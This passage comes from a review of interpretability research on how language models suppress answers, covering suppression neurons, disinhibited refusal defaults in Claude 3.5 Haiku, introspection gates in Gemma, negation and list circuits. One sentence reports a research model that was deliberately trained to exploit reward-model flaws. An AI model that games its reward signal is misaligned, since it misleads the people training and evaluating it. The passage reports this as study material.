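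Entropy neurons may also have little to do with the change in confidence that follows post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the ten clearest entropy neurons in the last layer before and after this stage. The two sets contained mostly the same neurons, with very similar output weights, and the researchers conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. This conclusion is too strong because a neuron can become more or less active even if its output weights don't change. Ruling out such a change would require comparing the neurons' activations on the same prompts before and after post-training.

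None of these studies ablated the dense suppression neurons of the last layers as a group and measured the effect on confidence. Evidence about entropy neurons doesn't carry over to suppression neurons, because entropy neurons are a separate and tiny population. Gerstner and Schütze count two entropy neurons and 410 suppression neurons in OLMo-7B.

Suppression neurons also appear in newer designs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts them in models that run the same block of layers several times. Most of these models have their prediction and suppression neurons mainly in the final layers, which run only once. In one model, Ouro, they also appear inside the repeated block. The researchers connect this with other evidence that Ouro's intermediate state comes close to a next-token prediction at the end of each pass, which the next pass then has to convert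 back. If so, these neurons appear wherever a model turns its internal state into a prediction, even if that happens before the final layers.

Late suppression can also make the answer worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines how Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B count the occurrences of a letter in a word. The residual stream contains the correct count, but Qwen tends to answer "1" whatever the word, and Llama answers almost at random. The researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer and found that a few late MLP and attention components, mostly in the last two layers, shift probability from the correct answer to a wrong one. Hedging doesn't explain this case well, because it would make the model less sure of its answer without changing which answer it gives.

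However, the study measures suppression by the gap between the two probabilities, which also widens if a component promotes the wrong answer without acting on the correct one. The researchers computed this gap only for prompts the model got wrong, where something must have favoured the wrong answer by the end. To separate suppression from promotion, they would need to measure the correct answer's logit relative to the average over the vocabulary, both on these prompts and on those the model got right.

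## Default responses that other features switch off

The negative heads and suppression neurons described so far mostly respond to a particular word that the model is becoming more likely to predict. Inhibition can also switch off a feature that is active by default in a certain kind of context, such as any question to a chatbot. Other features inhibit it when there is evidence that it doesn't apply.

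Suppose every question contributes 3 to a feature that makes the model decline to answer, and recognizing the subject contributes −4. For an unfamiliar subject, the total is 3, so the model declines. For a familiar one, the total is −1, so the feature is inactive and the model can answer. Recognition makes an answer more likely without supporting any particular answer. This is called disinhibition, where something becomes active because another signal has inhibited whatever was suppressing it.

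### The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a circuit of this kind by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model apologized and said it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Training on ordinary text rewards these guesses, because such sentences nearly always end with a sport. Fine-tuning then discourages guessing when the model answers as the Assistant, the character it plays in chats.

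In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sports push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect. The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that are active on almost any chat prompt, and "unknown name" features also promote them. The "unknown name" features seem to be on by default too, since the tokens of the name and a general feature for first names are enough to activate them.

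When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, which become weaker or inactive. The researchers had to look for the "can't answer" features specifically, because attribution graphs omit inactive features.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the model itself. When they activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

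The Batkin result is good evidence that these features can switch the refusal off. The Jordan result is harder to interpret. If the researchers reversed the sign of the features, as they did on other prompts, the reversal alone could have activated the "can't answer" features, even if those features aren't on by default.

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt failed to produce a refusal, and most interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

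It is also unclear whether the "can't answer" features inhibit the answer itself. They promote an apology, which could outscore "Basketball" as the first word of the reply even if the features don't lower the score of "Basketball". The inhibition in this circuit acts on the refusal, and "Basketball" becomes more likely because the apology no longer competes with it.

An earlier paper, *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando, 2024), used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew. This is evidence that recognition affects whether the model refuses, though steering alone can't show whether refusing is the default.

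### A familiar name without an answer

If recognizing a name switches the refusal off, the model should make mistakes about people it has heard of but knows little about. Lindsey's team found an example when they asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

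On the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. Activating them inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features and made the model invent an answer, with a stronger effect at higher settings. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them substantially increased the activation of the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model refuse.

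The signal that permits an answer seems to depend more on whether the model recognizes the name than on whether it knows the fact. Once the refusal is off, a model that doesn't know the fact makes a plausible guess. This explains one hallucination convincingly, but the researchers didn't measure how many others arise the same way.

### How common are such defaults?

Nobody knows how common default circuits are. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as existence proofs from a biased sample. The features also come from a replacement model, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may use a different mechanism from the original model even when it reproduces the original's outputs exactly on a prompt. The changes in Haiku's actual answers are therefore stronger evidence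 than the graphs.

Haiku also seems to use English as its default output language. When the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, the features for an English quotation mark inhibit other features that lower "large" in English and raise its equivalent in other languages. They do little to promote "large" directly. The strongest negative connection of one such quotation-mark feature is to a feature that promotes the word for "large" in Romance languages and suppresses it elsewhere, especially in English. This is disinhibition in the strict sense, with two inhibitory steps in a row. Swapping the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer, but it didn't test the double inhibition separately.

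### Gates and evidence carriers in Gemma 3 27B

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied a stranger default response. For a concept such as "bread", they took Gemma 3 27B's activation on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They added four times the resulting vector to the residual stream at layer 37 of 62 and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". Over 500 concepts, the model reported one about 38% of the time, and it never did so when nothing had been injected.

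The researchers first looked for the layers responsible by replacing the output of each later MLP layer with its average without injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing the outputs of whole attention layers in the same way changed little.

They then used transcoders to look for features that favour the answer "No", with a score based on direct logit attribution:

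score = activation × (decoder vector · difference between the output directions for "Yes" and "No")

The 200 features with the most negative scores became the candidate "gates". (They are unrelated to the gated neurons of newer MLP layers.) On ordinary text, many of them are active just before a "no", as in "can't say no" or a list of questions and answers. In the experiment, their activation is often highest without any injection and falls as the researchers add or subtract more of the concept vector, forming an upside-down V when plotted against injection strength.

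A single feature that reads the injected direction can't be most active without an injection and less active under injections of either sign, because if adding the vector lowers its total input, subtracting the vector raises it. Two earlier features can together produce this pattern in a later gate feature. Let s be the injection strength. One earlier feature has activation s when s is positive, the other has activation −s when s is negative, and each is otherwise inactive. If the gate receives a constant input of 5 and has a weight of −1 from each of them, its total input is 5 − |s|. Its activation is then 5 without an injection, 2 when s is 3 or −3, and 0 when s reaches 5 or −5.

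Macar and colleagues therefore searched for earlier features that grow steadily more active as the injection gets stronger, correlate with detection and with naming the concept, and have negative virtual weights to the top gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these features, which they call evidence carriers. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to interjections or informal transitions. Carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

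Removing carriers and measuring the activation of the top-ranked gate, feature 9959 in layer 45 (L45 F9959), gives better evidence of inhibition than the negative weights, which the search required. For six example concepts, removing all the carriers raised the gate's activation from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950. Removing just the top 5% of carriers had a substantial effect, whereas removing features with weak connections to the gate had almost none. Two other gates gave similar results. The direction of the effect is not surprising, because the researchers chose carriers for their expected effect on the gate, but its size shows that carriers strongly suppress the gate during an injection.

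Gate activity also affects the answer. In this study, ablating a feature means returning it to its value without injection, not setting it to zero. This usually switches a gate back on, so ablating gates makes the model deny the injection more often. The reverse experiment sets features to their injected values on a prompt without an injection.

| Prompt | Change | Detection before | Detection after |
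|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | Return gates to uninjected values | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Injected | Return 441,000 carriers to uninjected values | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Not injected | Give gates their injected values | 0% | up to 25.1% |
| Not injected | Give carriers their injected values | 0% | about 10.5% |

In the third row, the model claims to detect an injection that never happened, much as Haiku names a sport for Michael Batkin once its refusal is switched off. Returning the gates to their uninjected values affected the model's ability to name the concept less than its ability to detect the injection. When the researchers supplied the start of a "Yes" answer, accuracy at naming the concept fell from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detecting an injection and identifying it rely on partly separate mechanisms.

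The team also tested the 200 features that most directly promote "Yes". Returning them to their uninjected values hardly changed detection, and giving them their injected values on uninjected prompts produced almost no detection. This is the most direct evidence in either model that a change of answer depends on removing support for one response rather than adding support for the other. It doesn't rule out a role for features that promote "Yes" indirectly, because the score would miss them.

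The upside-down V could also come from normalization. A large injected vector, like the output of an entropy neuron, causes normalization to scale down everything else in the residual stream. This could weaken any feature that is active by default, whichever way the vector points, without any inhibitory connection. Normalization probably isn't the whole explanation, because removing the carriers affected the gates much more than removing the control features did. Measuring the gates with the normalization denominators frozen would have been a useful check.

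L45 F9959 also explains little of why the model detects some concepts more often than others. The model detects "trees" 97% of the time and never detects "monuments", yet carriers suppress the gate for both. The gate's activation has a correlation of −0.228 with detection, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

### Other brakes on the answer "Yes"

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and a direction in the residual stream controls much of this behaviour. Like the gates, this direction helps keep the model from reporting an injection. When Macar and colleagues removed it from Gemma, detection at half the usual injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates still showed their upside-down V, so they don't depend on the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that training a model to deny having thoughts or internal states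 also suppresses accurate reports of injections.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that the last layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B suppress an answer that earlier layers favor. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when they converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

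Adding a text about how a model might detect injections raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9% for prompts with an injection, compared with 0.8% for prompts without one. The default also depends on the prompt. After a poetic text about salience and attention, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% without any injection, and injecting a concept lowered that probability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't identify which components cause the late drop. Those components could be promoting "no" or suppressing "yes".

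### Gate heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar mechanism in attention heads. They showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept vector at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They read the answer directly from the logits, while Macar's team used another language model to judge free-form replies.

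They trained a selection procedure to find the 32 heads in the middle layers that most affected whether the model reported a position. They call these gate heads. As in the Gemma study, they swapped the heads' outputs between runs with and without an injection.

| Model | "None" on injected prompts, before → after restoring uninjected outputs | Position reported on uninjected prompts, before → after supplying injected outputs |
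|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% → 81.5% | 10.6% → 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% → 60.7% | 37.2% → 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% → 80.7% | 12.2% → 62.6% |

One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at another, the model named the word from the router's run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate's run in 3% to 5%. When they instead combined gate outputs from a run without an injection with router outputs from a run with one, the model still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials.

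In both studies, whether a model reports an injection is partly separate from what it reports about it. Restoring a limited set of components to their normal state brings back the negative answer, even though information about the injection is still available elsewhere. The head study shows this in three model families.

However, the head study doesn't show that the negative answer depends on a default that something inhibits. Swapping the gate heads' outputs would give the same result whether their normal output promotes "none" or their output during an injection promotes reporting a position. Measuring each output's direct effect on the logits would help distinguish these possibilities.

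The studies also seem to disagree about attention, which had little effect on detection in Macar's experiments, but the difference probably comes from the tasks. Zou and colleagues inject the vector at an earlier word, so attention has to carry the information to the position where the model answers. Macar's team leaves the vector in place while the model writes its answer. The gate heads could supply information to MLP features like those in Gemma 3 27B, but Zou and colleagues didn't study MLPs, and nobody has tested this.

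The teams disagree more substantially about what the models detect. Macar's team suggests that the carriers together cover the space of possible anomalies. Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same length as the concept vectors, and the models reported a position no more often than without an injection. They conclude that the mechanism responds to concepts, not to disturbances in general. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best but did not select among the random directions. However, Pearson-Vogel's team, which used nine concepts chosen for variety, also found almost no response to random noise.

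### Why "on unless inhibited"?

Some defaults are hard to build without inhibition. Unfamiliar names have nothing in common except that the model doesn't recognize them, so an "unknown name" feature has to be active when recognition features are inactive. The theorem about non-negative networks implies that something must then lower one value as another rises. The model could keep its refusal off until the "unknown name" feature promotes it, but that feature would still need to be on by default, and something would still need to inhibit it.

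This doesn't explain why the refusal needs an inhibitor too. Suppose an apology always has a logit of 3, and recognizing Michael Jordan raises the logit of "Basketball" from 1 to 6. The model answers correctly although nothing has inhibited the apology. Inhibiting the refusal may be simpler, since one connection can allow any answer to outrank it, even one with weak support. Without that connection, the model would have to raise every possible answer above the apology's fixed logit. Neither team tests this explanation.

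Detecting an injection doesn't require an inhibited default either. The carriers could instead promote a "Yes" feature that stays off until their combined activity crosses a threshold. Ordinary training contains no injected vectors, so it can't have favoured the gates for helping to detect injections. Since the gates respond to "no" in ordinary text, they more likely help the model answer questions in general, and the injection happens to disturb them. Macar and colleagues say that the experiment is highly artificial and that the mechanism may not extend to other kinds of self-report.

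Lindsey and colleagues suggest how Haiku's default response developed. A model learns to guess in pretraining, and fine-tuning then has to stop it from guessing in chats. The easiest way to do this might be to connect the new response to the chat format itself and learn the exceptions afterwards. Another model in their study supports the idea that fine-tuning makes such broad connections. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Features for those flaws became active in every chat, even when they were irrelevant, and the researchers think this was the simplest solution in training.

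### What changes during training

The Haiku experiments don't show when the "can't answer" circuit formed, because the "Pickleball" answer came from the finished model without its chat format, not from a version saved before fine-tuning. The researchers also noticed that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few features for refusing harmful requests. This may reflect the text used to train the dictionaries as much as any change in the model.

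Macar and colleagues compared Gemma before and after post-training. The base model claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so it didn't reliably answer "No" and couldn't tell the two apart. None of its layers stood out as layer 45 did after post-training. In the base model, the upside-down V was much weaker in two of the gates they examined, including L45 F9959, and absent in a third.

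The paper's conclusion that base models lack the circuit goes slightly further than this evidence. The researchers examined both versions with a transcoder trained on the post-trained model, so they could have missed base-model gates that use other directions. The results show that post-training greatly strengthens these particular gates, whether it creates them or builds on something weaker.

To find which training stage produced the behaviour, the researchers tested four saved versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base model and the version trained to imitate example answers both often reported injections that hadn't happened. False reports fell to almost zero after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

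The researchers then trained the imitation-stage model themselves on 5,000 such pairs. The table gives the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false reports, in percentage points.

| Further training | Correct minus false |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO | +14.4 |

The contrast between better and worse answers therefore matters, not just exposure to good ones. The topic was less important, since DPO on pairs from any one of eight domains, including mathematics and code, improved on the starting model. The result fits the idea that preference training establishes "No" as the default, but it concerns only OLMo's behaviour. When the researchers trained Gemma's base model with DPO themselves, it reached at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's post-trained version, so other parts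 of post-training probably contribute. Testing whether OLMo acquires gates at the same stage would require transcoders for its saved versions, and few open models have them.

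## Negation and competing answers: suppression against construction

The circuits in the previous section determine whether a model answers at all. When it does answer, it usually has several candidates, and it can select one by promoting it or by suppressing the others. Some tasks allow researchers to compare these two mechanisms.

### Factual recall by addition

Simple factual prompts seem to need only promotion. Chughtai and colleagues, who defined the additive mechanism described earlier, studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They found subject heads, which respond to "Colosseum", relation heads, which respond to "country", and mixed heads, which respond to both. MLP layers at the last position also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

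The researchers sorted the heads by splitting each one's contribution to the correct answer's logit according to which tokens it came from. In a subject head, the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, and in a relation head the ratio is reversed.

The components work largely independently. One subject head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". As a result, wrong answers often score highly. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranks first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. These high scores do little harm because softmax turns a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. A word 4 logits behind is about 55 times less likely.

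Chughtai and colleagues illustrate additive mechanisms with a classifier for numbers divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is above zero only for multiples of 6, although neither circuit can identify them alone. Their definition covers only positive contributions, so finding additive mechanisms in factual recall doesn't rule out suppression there as well.

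### Why "not" needs an interaction

The effect of "not" has to depend on the concept that follows it, so it can't be another fixed term in such a sum. Suppose "not" always added the same amount, n, to the lead of "frog" over "dog". Without "not", the prompt "An animal that is an amphibian is a" might give "frog" a lead of 3, and the same prompt with "mammal" a lead of −3. Inserting "not" should reverse both leads, but that requires n to be both below −3 and above 3, which is impossible.

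Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could complete a prompt of the form "X that is not Y is". On the suppression hypothesis, it promotes words related to X (animals) and then suppresses those that have property Y (amphibians). On the construction hypothesis, it first combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation, which then promotes suitable answers such as mammals.

They tested these hypotheses on 162 questions, half written by hand and half by GPT-4, each phrased in four ways to give 648 entries. Every entry has a negated prompt and a positive one, with an answer for each. For example, "dog" is the answer for an animal that is not an amphibian, and "frog" is the answer for one that "is indeed" an amphibian. A model gets this negated prompt right if "dog" has a higher logit than "frog".

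A second measure, sensitivity, is the share of entries in which "not" shifts the logits in the right direction, even if the answer stays the same. If "dog" trails "frog" by 4 logits on the positive prompt and by 1 on the negated prompt, the model answers the negated prompt incorrectly, but the entry still counts toward sensitivity.

The table shows the results, in percent, for six base models of around 7 billion parameters. The last column gives accuracy after the intervention described below.

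| Model | Positive prompts correct | Sensitivity | Negated prompts correct | Negated prompts correct, late attention restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 95.2 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 54.0 | 68.7 |

The models respond to "not" almost every time but give the right answer only about half the time. Averaging over several acceptable answers per prompt, instead of using one, gave similar results. Neither measure distinguishes suppression from construction, because the gap between "dog" and "frog" changes by the same amount whether "dog" rises by 3 or "frog" falls by 3.

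### Late heads that override the negation

Zhou and colleagues suspected that later layers were overriding a correct computation. To test this, they let heads at the last position attend only to the first token, which carries no information, and the current token. Heads already place 64% to 80% of their attention on these two tokens, so this restriction should disturb the model less than deleting the heads' output would.

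In Llama-3.1-8B, restricting attention from layer 17 of 32 onward raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. In all six models, the best starting layer was in the second half. By that layer, accuracy on positive prompts had almost reached its normal level, and the later attention layers helped only with positive prompts. The researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure the gain, which inflates the gain slightly but probably can't account for 17 percentage points.

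The heads responsible are described as "shortcut" heads, which promote words associated with "amphibian" as if "not" were absent. But the measure compares only two logits, so the gain would look the same if these heads were suppressing "dog" instead. The heads also can't explain all the errors, since the models still get about a third of the negated prompts wrong without them.

The bias appears early in training. In versions of OLMo-2 saved during training, accuracy on negated prompts drops sharply, then partly recovers, even though the model is sensitive to negation from early on. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar dip on sentences about Mary and John, where crude copying developed before the mechanism that corrects it.

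Copying can also compete with the right answer when a model must reverse the sentiment of a text. *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) uses prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". In GPT-2, attention heads 10.1 and 10.4 copy the original word, "good", while a separate circuit of MLP layers and attention heads combines "good" with the label "Negative" to produce a word such as "bad". Adjusting the strength of key heads made the model reverse the sentiment more often without changing more of the text. If the prompt ends in "is not" instead, "good" is the right answer, so copying it no longer conflicts with the task.

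### Where the model combines "not" with the concept

To find the layers that process negation correctly, Zhou and colleagues intervened on a few attention layers at a time. They either restricted attention at the last position, as before, or replaced the attention output there with its value on the positive prompt. Both interventions sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the results for Mistral-7B were similar. Restricting attention around layer 17 raised accuracy, as expected given the shortcut heads.

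Information about negation reaches the position of the concept it applies to before layer 14. By layer 4, a simple classifier applied to the residual stream at "amphibian" could distinguish negated prompts from positive ones almost perfectly. The attention layers around layer 14 then seem to carry the combined information to the last position, where the model predicts the answer.

The researchers converted the attention outputs at the last position into scores for every word in the vocabulary. When the concept was "gas", the highest-scoring words included "solid". For "in Asia" they included "America", and for "located near the ocean" they included "inland". When the concept was "Europe", the lowest-scoring words included "Europeans" and "europe". The same layers therefore seem to promote words that fit the negated phrase and suppress words that fit the concept itself.

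To count how often construction and suppression occur, Zhou and colleagues had another language model label the ten highest-scoring words from each of layers 10 to 18. In over 80% of prompts, it found at least one word related to "not Y" in at least one layer. When they applied the same procedure to the lowest-scoring words, it found words related to Y in over 30% of prompts. They conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction is more prominent.

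### What the 80% and the 30% measure

These figures measure how often a relevant word appears, not how strongly the model promotes or suppresses it. Suppose the attention output raises the logit for "mammal" by 0.3 in every prompt and lowers the logit for "frog" by 3 in a third of them. Construction would then be more common, but suppression would have the larger average effect.

The criterion is also easy to meet by chance. Each prompt has 90 opportunities for a match, with ten words from each of nine layers. If each word independently had a 1.8% chance of seeming related to "not Y", about 80% of prompts would contain a match. If the chance were 0.4% for words related to Y, about 30% would. A higher rate for "not Y" is plausible because far more words are compatible with not being a gas than are associated with gas. This calculation is rough, since the actual words are not independent. The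 instructions to the labelling model also included an example that accepted "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable" because it could relate to not decomposing.

Chance probably doesn't explain all the matches, since both counts peak at layer 14, where interventions do the most damage. However, a genuine match isn't necessarily evidence of construction, because under the suppression hypothesis the model also begins by promoting words related to X. If "mammal" scores highly in a prompt about an animal that isn't an amphibian, the word "animal" alone could be the reason. Labelling the promoted words on the positive prompts too would show how many of the matches depend on "not".

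Zhou and colleagues did make this comparison in a smaller analysis of sparse autoencoder features in the later MLP layers. They looked for features that favoured the right answer more on negated prompts than on positive ones. One such feature, found for operating systems that are not open source, promotes "Windows" and ".exe". They manually examined about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable promoting features, covering 8 of the prompts. The words that these features suppress were mostly uninterpretable. This is more direct evidence of construction than the 80% figure, but the sample is too small to show that construction generally matters more than suppression.

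A better test would measure the logits for "dog" and "frog" separately, each relative to the vocabulary average, first with the attention layers around layer 14 active and then with them restricted. If the restriction mainly lowered "dog", negation would work mostly by constructing a competing answer, and if it mainly raised "frog", mostly by suppressing the negated one. The result might vary by concept, because "not a gas" leaves few alternatives while "not an amphibian" leaves thousands of animals.

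The study doesn't test whether features inhibit each other. An attention output can lower the logit for "Europe" without making any Europe feature less active. Or a feature for "solid" might become active because "not" has weakened a "gas" feature that would otherwise inhibit it. In that case, construction at the level of words would depend on inhibition between features. Testing this would require removing the negation signal at "gas" and recording which later features become more or less active.

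### Listing several answers

When a model lists three Chinese cities, it must avoid repeating the ones it has already given. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct do this by promoting all the cities and suppressing those already listed, rather than by promoting a different city each time.

Each model had to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and the analysis included only lists in which all three answers were correct. That left 122 of 168 countries for Llama, but only 261 of 2,077 artists and 1,285 of 8,790 actors. Accuracy is low partly because answers had to match the title in the database exactly.

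Suppose the model is listing Chinese cities, has written "Beijing" and is about to write "Shanghai". In the middle layers, attention copies information about "China" to the last position. MLP layers then promote Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, even though Beijing is already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, attention starts to lower the logit for "Beijing", and the MLP layers lower it too. When the model is choosing the third city, they suppress both "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

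Yan and Jia traced the suppression by splitting the attention output according to its source tokens. Late in the model, the part that comes from "Beijing" lowers the logit for "Beijing". Copy suppression would produce this effect, but the analysis covers whole attention layers rather than individual heads.

MLP layers can't read earlier positions directly, so they depend on attention for information about the earlier answers. Blocking attention from the last position to those answers made the outputs of late MLP layers favour them more and the new answers less. The word "Beijing" therefore helps the model recall Shanghai as well as avoid Beijing.

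A further experiment added noise to the earlier answers and then restored the original activations in selected parts of the model. Some restorations raised the probability of the correct next answer by about 0.55. This confirms that the earlier answers strongly affect the next one, but they could do so by suppressing repeats or by promoting new answers. A more specific test would block only the late attention to "Beijing" and check how often the model writes "Beijing" again.

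The evidence for suppression is even stronger in this task than in negation, because the task compares answers of the same kind. The model promotes all three cities, and its late layers then lower the logits of only those already listed. A shift common to all logits would affect all three cities equally.

The tasks also differ in what the model has to exclude. "Beijing" appears in the prompt, so a head can attend to it and lower its score, whereas the words that "not an amphibian" rules out, such as "frog" and "newt", don't appear there. Construction is easier when the excluded concept has a natural alternative, as "gas" has "solid", but the cities of China other than Beijing share no such description. This may be why models rely so heavily on suppression in lists, though nobody has tested that explanation.

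The late MLP layers could come to favour "Beijing" less in two ways. Features that promote "Beijing" could become less active because attention has written against the direction they read, which would be inhibition between features, or features that suppress "Beijing" could become more active. Measuring the total MLP output can't separate these possibilities, but a transcoder could if the analysis included features that had become inactive.

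### A known fact against the context

Suppression can also help determine whether a model outputs a fact it learned in training or repeats a false statement from the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 of the "Redefine" prompts mentioned earlier, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false answer (here "Google") a higher probability than the true one ("Apple") in 96% of cases.

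Ortu and colleagues measured how much each attention head raised the logit of "Google" relative to that of "Apple". Several heads in layers 7 to 10 raised it strongly. Two copy-suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70% of the total effect in the opposite direction. These heads attend to "Google" rather than "iPhone" and lower the "Google" logit by an average of 1.13 and 1.05, respectively. They contribute less to the "Apple" logit than the average head in their layers, so they don't specifically promote "Apple".

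The 70% is a share only of the opposition to the false word, and that opposition usually fails. Removing both heads lowered the share of prompts on which the fact won from 4.13% to 0.65%. Suppression therefore accounts for most of the few factual answers that GPT-2 gives here, but it changes the winner on only about 3.5% of prompts. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of prompts on which the fact won to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%. These increases show what the heads can do at five times their normal strength, which is more than they do in ordinary use.

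Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and found a flaw in its data. The model was supposed to give the right fact for every prompt when the false statement was left out, but GPT-2 did so for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. They built a new set of 6,098 prompts that met this condition, and the main results held.

They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows the number of prompts on which GPT-2 chose each answer, first with the two heads' attention to the false word at normal strength and then with it multiplied by five. Both sets include only prompts where the model originally chose either the fact or the context's answer.

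| Prompt | Heads' attention | Fact | Context's answer | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | × 5 | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | × 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

Changing the prompt to a question helped the factual answers about as much as strengthening the heads did. Much of the false answer's original lead therefore came from the repeated wording, which makes copying easy.

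The last row supports Campregher and colleagues' finding that the heads weaken the copied word without supplying the fact. With the heads strengthened, the model gave the context's answer on 1,996 fewer prompts, but gave the fact on only 593 more. On the rest, it gave some other answer. With the repeated sentence, the fact gained over 90% of the prompts that the context's answer lost, presumably because it was usually the next most likely answer.

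The factual answer also wins more often when the two answers have similar meanings. In Pythia-6.9B, it won nearly 45% of the time for the most similar pairs. Copy suppression doesn't readily explain this, because it can also make words related to its target less likely. If anything, it should suppress the factual answer more when the two answers are alike.

The heads are much harder to find in a newer model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the context's answer. Switching it off, or multiplying the attention of the two most fact-favouring heads by five, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The competition may be spread over more heads in this model, or the method may have missed the important ones because it measures only each head's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later layers. Yan and Jia found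 clear suppression in the late layers of Llama 3 8B, so newer models suppress words from the context, at least in lists.

The competition study shows suppression of a word, but not of the knowledge behind the other answer or of any feature for Google. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are in the last two of GPT-2's twelve layers, so they can influence few other components. They can change the answer just by lowering the word's logit.

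### Concepts that a model is told to avoid

Chughtai and colleagues suggested studying prompts such as "Never say 'Paris'. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Such an instruction could inhibit the features for Paris throughout the model, or leave them active and only make the model less likely to write the word.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for traces of forbidden concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which telling people not to think of a white bear could bring it to mind. The researchers used 17 concepts and 136 contexts, such as "Describe an arctic environment". They tested each context in five versions: alone, with an instruction to include the concept, with an instruction not to mention it, with a ban on a description of it, and with a ban on something unrelated.

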